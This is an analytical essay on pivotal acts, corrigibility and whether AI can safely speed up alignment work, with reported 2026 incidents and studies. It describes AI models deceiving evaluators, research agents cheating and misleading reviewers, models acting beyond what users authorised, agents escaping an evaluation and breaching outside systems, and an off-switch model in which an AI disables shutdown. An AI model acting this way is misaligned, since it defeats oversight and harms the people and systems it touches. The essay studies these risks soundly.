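*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed early proposals for using language models in this way. It describes a powerful model that predicts what would be observed in the world, given a prompt. Users might describe a researcher starting a project, then ask for the report that the researcher writes a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict the year of work in between. Users could also ask what alignment researchers would discover after a nuclear war that prevented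 anyone from building AGI. The war would be hypothetical, but people in the real world could use the predicted discoveries.

Producing safety research was the first use on their list of possible pivotal acts. They also suggested:

- asking what would happen after the release of a particular AGI, and trusting the answer only if it was a disaster, since an AI that had seized power might make the world look fine;
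- predicting the effects of arguments and plans over a few days, to find out how best to persuade developers to slow down or join forces;
- developing brain emulation or very small-scale manufacturing;
- predicting profitable inventions in other fields, and spending the money on safety work or on hiring researchers away from building AGI.

These suggestions vary widely in strength. Hubinger and colleagues used "pivotal act" for anything that substantially lowers the risk from AI. By Yudkowsky's stricter definition, profits from predicted inventions seem no more pivotal than profits from the stock market. Hubinger and colleagues admitted it was unclear how anyone would use brain emulation or tiny factories to reduce the risk. The warning could matter more, but only if every developer believed it.

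"Conditioning Predictive Models" warns that the more impressive the result users ask for, the less likely it is that unaided people would have produced it, and the more likely the model is to predict the output of a hostile superintelligence instead, which could be manipulative. Asking for too little is also risky, because somebody else may destroy the world in the meantime. The paper expects the approach, even at its best, to yield only what some person or group could conceivably achieve without AI.

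Hubinger and colleagues were especially worried about other developers. Once one team had a model this good, others would soon have one too, and trying a careless prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model. Even a team member who asked the model what share prices would be when they retired might expose themselves to manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues thought that powerful predictive models would probably also bring AGI closer, leaving little time to use them for safety. They therefore expected steady use of improving models to be more realistic than one decisive act. For example, an early model might imitate a single researcher who is well rested and in a good mood every day.

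These proposals are now mainly of historical interest. They depended on the model remaining a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether it would after developers trained it further with rewards, as companies now routinely do. Better assistants haven't settled the alignment problem either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still calls the problem unsolved.

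### Time pressure from inside

Thomas Cederborg argued in a 2024 post that even if an act removed every outside rival, the people in charge might still have to hurry because of one another. He calls this internal time pressure.

His scenario is deliberately generous. A group of people enhance themselves in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They then build a limited AI that uploads them, ends the threat from all competing projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. It also guarantees that any AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they choose. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI or to take away the vote of a member whose enhancement has gone wrong.

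The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, these members may lose their votes, and with them any say in the long-run future. This gives them a reason to push for launching now, using an existing proposal that has no known serious flaw. They are also the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They could argue, truthfully, that waiting is dangerous because further enhancement might change people's values.

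The proposal may have a flaw that nobody has had time to find. Cederborg argues that skill at making an AI pursue a goal is different from skill at judging the goal, much as knowing how to land someone on the Moon is different from foreseeing how the landing will affect society. His main evidence is a published version of CEV in which a kind of parliament represents everyone's wishes. That version gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and this went unnoticed for years.

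The scenario depends on many details, and any particular version of it is unlikely, but the mechanism is more general. Cederborg also imagines that ordinary people control the limited AI and can launch a sovereign AI with a two-thirds vote. A two-thirds majority that is shrinking every year has a reason to launch one before it loses the votes to do so. A waiting period that no majority could shorten would reduce this pressure, but somebody would have to choose its length and make sure that no later majority could repeal it.

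In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi conclude that people should start examining possible goals for a sovereign AI now, instead of relying on a pivotal act to give them time to do it later. They doubt that AI assistants will solve the problem, because it may be hard to build sufficiently helpful ones without accidentally setting part of the goal first.

Cederborg originally called his post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". A commenter objected that an act which doesn't gain ample time isn't pivotal. Another pointed to the fifty uploads, which Arbital counts as a pivotal act even though they might fail. Cederborg removed the term from the title for a different reason. A pivotal act has to be good on balance, and he hadn't meant to imply that shutting down all rivals was. Doing so makes extinction less likely, but it also makes it more likely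 that somebody successfully launches an AI with a terrible goal.

The table rates the candidates on three tests. An act is sufficient if it would end the acute risk period without a further breakthrough, and lasting if its protection would hold until alignment is solved. "Superhuman" here includes AI that outperforms people only in some fields of science and engineering. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has tried any of these acts.

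| Act | Sufficient? | Lasting? | Needs superhuman AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enhancement of human intelligence | No. The enhanced people must still solve alignment before anyone builds a dangerous AGI. | The abilities could last, but they give no protection by themselves. | Not in principle, though without it the work could take generations. |
| Uploading researchers | No. The researchers may fail or be too late. | Only while the team stays ahead of its rivals. | Probably, for the neuroscience and engineering. |
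| Directly preventing hostile superintelligences | Yes, if it reaches every developer. | Only with continued enforcement. Destroying chips once would not last. | Yes in Yudkowsky's version. An international halt might not need it. |
| Nanotechnology | No. It is a means to another act. | Depends on the act it serves. | Probably, if it has to arrive within a short lead. |
| AI that speeds up alignment research | No. Someone must solve alignment and then use the solution to stop others. | Only if alignment research gains more speed than the race to AGI. | Not to begin with, but perhaps for a full solution. |

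## Can an AI be strong enough for the task and still safe?

Yudkowsky's version of direct prevention needs superhuman AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he denies that any AI is both strong enough for that job and too weak to kill everyone. He writes that people have looked for a "pivotal weak act" without success because none exists, and that there was never any reason why one should.

### The argument against weak pivotal acts

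Yudkowsky packs the argument into one paragraph. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A pivotal act has to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world, including people who don't want to stop.
2. People can't do this now. If they could, they wouldn't need to wait for AI.
3. So the AI has to do things that people couldn't work out how to do themselves.
4. An AI that can do such things could also do enormous harm, so its weakness won't keep anyone safe.
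5. Therefore, no AI that is safe because it is weak can carry out a pivotal act.

He calls an AI passively safe if it is too weak to do much damage. He compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

Stopping everyone is required almost by definition, but one AI needn't do it alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in arguing that many modest actions by many people and AI systems could add up to the same result. If so, it matters less that no weak AI can do the whole job, because each AI only has to do part of it.

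The claim that people can't do this now is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has the technology, or that the people who want the act done can't overcome everyone who doesn't. Yudkowsky's own explanation is mostly the second. He writes that you can't solve the problem now because your opponents are on roughly the same level as you. That applies to a private group or a single country, but the United States and China acting together already have the police, inspectors and armies to close most large data centres. MIRI itself now argues for a halt, and its introduction to that case, *The Problem* (2025), says governments can avert catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. If that is right, the obstacle for governments is political. Yudkowsky could answer that a halt only buys time while hardware and algorithms keep improving. Enforcing a halt for decades is partly a technological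 problem, because nobody has yet shown how to do it.

The distinction matters because a weak AI might help with a political obstacle even if it couldn't overpower anyone. Carlsmith suggests that AIs could negotiate, find deals that benefit both sides, help countries verify each other's promises, and design chips that report how their owners use them. None of this obviously requires an AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky gives a much less promising example of a weak act, which is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give people scientifically literate arguments. He says this wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He is surely right, but that doesn't rule out better examples.

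But an AI that could talk hostile leaders into a treaty they would otherwise reject wouldn't be weak, and Yudkowsky counts the ability to treat people as "manipulable machinery" among the abilities that make an AI lethal. Weak AI seems most useful where leaders already want an agreement but lack, for example, a way to check on each other.

The AI also may not need to be cleverer than people. A task can be out of reach because it would take 100,000 engineers several decades. Many AI systems, each about as capable as a good engineer, might supply that labour without any of them having an idea that a person couldn't have. Yudkowsky's phrase "things you could not figure out how to do yourself" leaves out this possibility.

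He argues that such an AI would be dangerous because abilities generalise. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones. AlphaFold 2 is a partial counterexample. The program predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it can't do much else. One LessWrong commenter hoped that somebody could likewise build an AI that designs nanotechnology but is no better than people at hacking or deception. The other side expected any AI that could design working nanotechnology to be far better than people at hacking, and able to model its operators in detail.

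AI companies currently train general systems, and the results fit Yudkowsky's view. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI says its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools, discover new security holes and develop attacks on secure systems without human help. But this doesn't show that a developer who tried to build a narrow system would fail.

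The argument works well for the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which a small team has to overpower everyone else within months. It works less well if governments cooperate, or if the work is done by a large number of AIs that are individually unremarkable.

### What safety would require

If the builders do need an AI that could kill everyone, they would want it to be as harmless as the job permits. Arbital calls this the principle of minimality. The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world. Danger here depends on the thinking the plan requires of the AI, not on how risky its physical actions look. For example, a plan that uses explosives but only needs chemistry might be safer than a quiet plan that needs the AI to predict in detail how politicians will react.

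The principle also applies to how the AI searches for solutions. An AI that searches every field at once for ways to reach its goal might find that the easiest way is to deceive its operators. So the builders would confine most searches to one field, such as materials science. They would make broader searches rare and visible to the programmers, and require permission for each one.

A task AGI suits this approach because it does limited jobs, like the one in Bensinger's example of the two strawberries. But it has to finish the job without wrecking anything else, and nobody can list everything it mustn't wreck. The builders could instead penalise it for changing the world more than a little. A pivotal act changes the world a great deal, though, so a penalty heavy enough to rule out every disaster would also rule out the act. The AI would need to distinguish the large change its operators want,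 and the unavoidable consequences of that change, from every other large change.

Corrigibility, meaning that the AI accepts correction and shutdown, is the plan's protection against mistakes. MIRI argues that it doesn't come naturally to an AI that is good at long tasks, because those tasks require it to keep finding ways around obstacles. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just like a wall. Shutting the AI down or giving it a new goal would also leave the ball at the bottom, so it has a reason to resist even without a human-like instinct for self-preservation.

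A simple model shows how this could catch people out. Suppose an AI cares only about finishing its task. It will finish with probability *p* if nobody interferes, and there is a probability *s* that its operators will shut it down first. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of finishing is *p*(1 − *s*). If it tries to disable the switch, its chance is *p* − *c*, where *c* is what it loses by trying, mainly because the operators might notice. Disabling the switch is then the better choice whenever

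*s* × *p* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 90% and *s* is 10%, so the left side is 9%. A clumsy AI for which *c* is 30% will leave the switch alone, while a cleverer AI with the same goal, for which *c* is 2%, will disable it. Operators who tested only the clumsy AI would have seen it obey perfectly.

Rewarding the AI for being switched off doesn't easily solve the problem. If the reward is worth less to it than *p*, the AI still has some reason to resist. If the reward is worth more, the AI has a reason to get itself shut down. If the two are equal, it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Real AI systems may not weigh options this neatly. Perhaps developers can train one to value being correctable for its own sake, but nobody has shown that that value would survive a large increase in ability.

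### A low bar

Yudkowsky's standard for success is modest. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for proofs, or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in building an AGI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the chance under 5% with slightly more effort.

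He also doesn't think the problem is impossible. He guesses that if researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they would need many attempts, which they won't get because the first serious failure at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone. He calls the first attempt at that level the "first critical try".

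This makes ordinary training poorly suited to the problem. Developers usually correct a model by letting it make mistakes and adjusting it afterwards, but they can't do this with mistakes that kill them. So whatever the AI learns while it is harmless has to carry over to when it is dangerous. Developers also can't let the AI practice the pivotal act itself through repeated failure. If the act is destroying the world's AI chips, for example, people would notice the failed attempts.

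Some problems might not appear early enough to study. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately acts more aligned than it is to fool its developers. If this problem arises about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of them will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. That estimate assumes we know nothing about the order, so it is weak evidence of how many problems will appear that late, but even one could be enough to make the AI unsafe.

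Critics who replied to *The Problem* mostly accept that there will be a first critical try, but they think developers can learn a lot beforehand. They argue that if AI improves gradually, developers will spend a long time with systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. A defender of MIRI's view answered by comparing this to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it will be able to burn the city down, and all the experience people have with it will come from before that day.

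The defender then supposed that two dozen things change between the harmless stage and the dangerous one. Perhaps developers notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six. That leaves six surprises. If each independently had a 90% chance of turning out harmless, the chance that all six would be harmless is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

A critic objected that a difference between two situations doesn't by itself make failure likely. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods would fail, MIRI would have to say which differences matter and why. The critic did grant that one difference matters a great deal, namely whether the AI would win a fight with its developers. An AI that is working against them will behave well for as long as it would lose. The same thing happens in the off-switch model, where the AI obeys until *c* falls far enough.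 So I expect gradual progress to help a lot with honest mistakes and much less with deliberate deception.

### Using AI before it becomes dangerous

Carlsmith accepts much of this and still thinks people should get as much help from AI as they can, without waiting for a radical breakthrough by human researchers. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI that is already safe to use improves alignment research, the measurement of risk, and society's ability to hold back AI development, which makes the next level of AI safe to use. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

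Carlsmith thinks the best time to put AIs to work on safety is a "sweet spot", in which they are capable enough to improve safety radically but have no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions against them. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, would widen the sweet spot. Past it, AIs could take over, and people would have to rely on them choosing not to. His plan is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and use the AIs for safety work.

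This requires less of AI than a pivotal act does. An AI in the sweet spot doesn't need to stop every rival, so Carlsmith can agree that no weak AI could do that and still expect weak AIs to be very useful. But somebody must keep AI development inside the sweet spot. A commenter on his essay pointed out that developers differ in what they can safely build, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

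Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists or would last long. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good. An AI that seeks power might sabotage that research while doing its other work well. AIs may also become good at building better AI long before they become good at alignment. He also admits that people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the brink and brake at the last second.

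MIRI's side doubts that an AI could be strong enough to do alignment research and still be safe. According to the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI able to solve alignment directly would be smart enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive, and researchers would be very unlikely to tell its correct solutions from incorrect ones. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes these resources and argues that MIRI is still reasoning within an older picture of AI.

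Another critic, replying to *The Problem*, estimated how much AI labour could achieve. If a company had AIs that matched top human experts and sincerely tried to do the right thing, they might supply 3 million years of labour per calendar year, with each copy working 50 times as fast as a person. A fifth of that, devoted to alignment, would equal over 10,000 experts each doing eight years of work in two months. A defender of MIRI replied that this begs the question by starting with aligned AIs. The critic agreed that companies might not manage to build such AIs, and put the chance that AIs this capable would scheme against their developers by default at about 40%. The calculation is still useful because it shows that aligning AIs of roughly human ability might be enough, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about much stronger AIs.

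Dividing the work among many weaker systems is another way to avoid relying on one dangerous AI. If each system handles a small part and none controls the whole, one bad system can't do much damage. This only works if the systems don't collude to break the rules. The Anthropic paper *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

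*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports a more alarming case, in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A plan that depends on confining each system to its own part of the work would need better barriers than that evaluation had.

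### Ten failures out of ten

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of Carlsmith's proposal during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They picked ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

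Five research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send it to a separate evaluator. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

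(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the methods did not eliminate the failures; according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

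The average results overstate the agents' advantage over people. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and experienced researchers 20%. But the 20% is the average for six people's proposals, while the 85% is the average for the best attempts from runs that each included many. When Anthropic compares the best results from each group, it puts the agents' advantage at 20%. The 28 researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

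A smaller experiment came closer to what a plan for superintelligence would need by having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The best of over 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the two models are very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities.

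These results support Carlsmith's claim that AI can do useful alignment work before it is able to take over. They are less relevant to the first critical try, because every failure had a test that was easy to run, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no test. They also expect that harder failures may appear only over days of work, in which case alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

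The study is also relevant to whether an AI can be made to do one task and nothing else. The small models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check for side effects because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Fixing one behaviour may therefore have damaged another without the check detecting it.

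The research agents also had a narrow task with explicit rules, which they sometimes broke. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a better score by chance. In ten it imitated the format of the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer; some cases fit more than one category. None of the winning methods came from cheating, and no harm followed. But if each task carried an independent 2.4% risk, the chance of completing a hundred tasks without cheating would be only about 9%.

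### Staying within the task

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends adds that it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how common these behaviours were.

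The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within bounds. This is close to MIRI's prediction that the same persistence which makes an AI useful on long tasks would also make it treat limits as obstacles. A more ordinary explanation is that training rewarded finished work too much and punished overstepping too little, which OpenAI might be able to fix. The company plans to investigate the cause. The tests caught the problem before release, as people who expect gradual progress would hope.

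Other results from the same month are less reassuring. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The delay did no harm in this case, but an AI capable of a pivotal act might escape its operators' control much faster.

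Tests before release can also miss the problem. After incidents with its own models, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added a hacking exercise that is deliberately broken so that it can't be solved within the rules. The model should stop rather than look for a solution outside them. A task AGI would likewise have to stop in the middle of a pivotal act if it could not finish within its rules, even if the act then failed.

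## Which organisation could be trusted with it?

Even if an AI reliably stayed within its task, its operators would still choose the task. MIRI's plan therefore also needs a project that is fit to be in charge. In November 2017, Yudkowsky replied to an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would need. He published the reply in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

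### Six tests for a project

Yudkowsky grades each quality in steps from "token" upwards, but he tends to count everything below "adequate" as a failure.

| Quality | Inadequate | Adequate | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in control expect AGI to be friendly automatically, or want to give it to everybody. | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger. | Owners or directors overrule the safety measures. |
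| Research closure | Staff may keep discoveries secret, but colleagues think them arrogant for it. | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people see only what they need. | Rivals use leaked ideas to build an unaligned AGI. |
| Operational security | Encryption and confidentiality agreements would stop an amateur. | Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. | A thief runs a stolen copy without its safeguards. |
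| Commitment to the common good | Leaders talk vaguely about democracy and sharing the benefits. | Leaders commit themselves to something like CEV in the long run, and to restraint until then. | The operators permanently impose a bad future. |
| Alignment mindset | Leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. | A technical leader can invent new safety measures and has the power to insist on them. | The project overlooks a fatal flaw of a kind nobody has met before. |
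| Resources | The project can compete with the second rank of developers. | It has a two-year lead. | Rivals catch up before the safety work is finished. |

The demands for secrecy and security come from a scenario Yudkowsky expected, in which the builders spend at least a year with an AGI they can't yet align well enough for a pivotal act. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought even a leak of the main ideas would let a rival build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour.

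The operators of the first task AGI would need to be committed to the common good because he expected it to be too limited to defend anybody against a real superintelligence. They would therefore have to stop others from creating one. The simplest way would be to do all work that needs AGI on their own system. They would then have a veto over uploading, intelligence enhancement and CEV, and a wrong veto could do permanent damage.

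This test assumes a particular purpose for the stable period. Yudkowsky defines long-term goodness as "the achievement of transhumanist astronomical goods", and he counts a command that forbids intelligence enhancement as a possible disaster. A project run by preservationists would fail this test however honest and careful it was. Someone who rejects his goal could still use the other five tests.

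Company directors normally control their staff, but under his test for command, the board of an adequate project wouldn't object if the technical leaders prepared to erase the AI in case the board tried to release it to the public. This protects the world from a reckless board but not from a reckless technical leader, who under the fifth test should also have almost unlimited influence within the organisation.

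Yudkowsky considered the alignment mindset the hardest quality to obtain, because people who lack it can't recognise it in others. He wrote that getting it essentially meant trusting him or Soares, although he wouldn't rule out a project under Christiano. Nobody can check for this mindset without relying on the judgement of someone who might be a candidate for the job, whereas an inspector can check whether there are guards in the server room. MIRI's research had largely failed by 2020, so even if its leaders had the right mindset, it wasn't enough.

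An organisation can't make up for weakness on one test with strength on another, and improving on one can make it do worse on another. Military-grade security would be excellent, for example, but Yudkowsky didn't see how a project could get it without handing power to somebody with an army. In 2017 he thought DeepMind might have a chance of saving the world if it became far more secretive and secure, somehow gained the right mindset and put trustworthy people in command. He placed OpenAI further behind.

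### When several groups can act alone

Even if ten projects passed all six tests, they could still cause a disaster that most of them would have voted against. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning groups can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. If the action is harmful, one over-optimistic group is enough to make it happen, even if the average group judges correctly.

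In their model, each group's estimate is the true value of the action, *V*, plus a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. When *V* is negative, a group wrongly judges the action good if its error is larger than −*V*, which has probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the errors of *n* groups are independent, the chance that at least one group acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

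If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With six groups (the leading developer and the five that Yudkowsky expected to catch up within two years), it is about 26%. To reduce the risk for ten groups to 5%, each group's chance of error would have to be about 0.5%.

Real AI developers probably don't make independent errors, because they hire from the same small field, read the same arguments and may soon consult similar AIs. Shared errors make it less likely that at least one of them goes wrong, but they also make voting, the most obvious remedy, less effective. If the ten groups voted and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken majority would be about three in a million. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 5%.

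Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks each group to become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this:

- The groups can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not settle the disagreement, and it is hard if the information is itself dangerous.
- Each group can ask what the action would be worth if every other group had judged it worse. In one version of the model, two groups should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and four groups only if it exceeds 1.
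- Each group can keep its opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, it can act only if it thinks a majority would agree.

The last of these has a precedent. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and they kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year.

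If only the AI developers able to carry out a pivotal act could vote on it, the vote would leave out everyone who had refused to build AGI. Bostrom and colleagues noticed the general problem that some groups can't take an action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. National laws have a similar weakness, because if every company obeys its government, the most optimistic country decides.

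Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem, because a single group could block a good act. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one does is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. In the case that worries Yudkowsky, another developer might destroy the world while the careful ones were still trying to agree.

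Let *m* be the chance that the act ends in catastrophe if a group goes ahead on its own judgement, and *m*′ the chance if it consults others first. Let *w* be the chance that somebody else destroys the world during the consultation. If the group can still act afterwards, waiting is safer when

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *m*′ < *m*.

If consultation would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, waiting is worth it as long as *w* is below about 16%. But *w* is also an estimate, and the group most frightened of its rivals will be the first to conclude that it can't wait. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the paper's examples, realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he changed his mind and set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

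Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse doesn't apply to every kind of agent, and fully rational agents can indeed allow for it. None of this gives much reassurance about a pivotal act, because a leak mostly gives other people something to argue about, whereas a group that has disabled every rival has also removed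 those best placed to correct it.

### What developers promised, and what followed

The companies closest to AGI have made public commitments that bear on several of Yudkowsky's tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that an earlier version implied a commitment to pause if Anthropic's models became more capable than it could show to be safe. The policy also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

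Yudkowsky's resources test is meant to prevent this situation, in which a developer feels unable to stop because rivals are close behind. The change also shows how little a company's own rule binds it. A company can still hold back without a rule, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement each time.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the accord encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. Anthropic had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture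 on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The negotiations that followed were partly about who controls the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

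Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has this status so far. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

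OpenAI has offered less. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

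That month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.

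These are serious questions for outsiders to investigate, but the conditions are restrictive. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may report a refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and concludes that it plausibly satisfies the White House accord but clearly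 falls short of Altman's promise.

Embedded evaluators make it easier to judge whether a company's leaders are telling the truth about their models. They mostly help with the tests for command and alignment mindset, and only by providing information. The published terms let them report a danger but not stop a training run. Embedding them also conflicts with Yudkowsky's idea of closure, since each outsider with deep access could leak secrets. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture even from METR, which may be sensible protection against theft but could also hide something an evaluator needs to know.

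Other parts of the record are harder to grade. Google DeepMind (2025) describes extensive research on the risk that an AI will deliberately get round its developers' safeguards. This research goes well beyond the vague awareness Yudkowsky calls "token", but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company could foresee a new kind of failure. On the public evidence, no developer has shown that it passes all six tests. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the strongest of these steps towards letting outsiders check.

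### Would a state do better?

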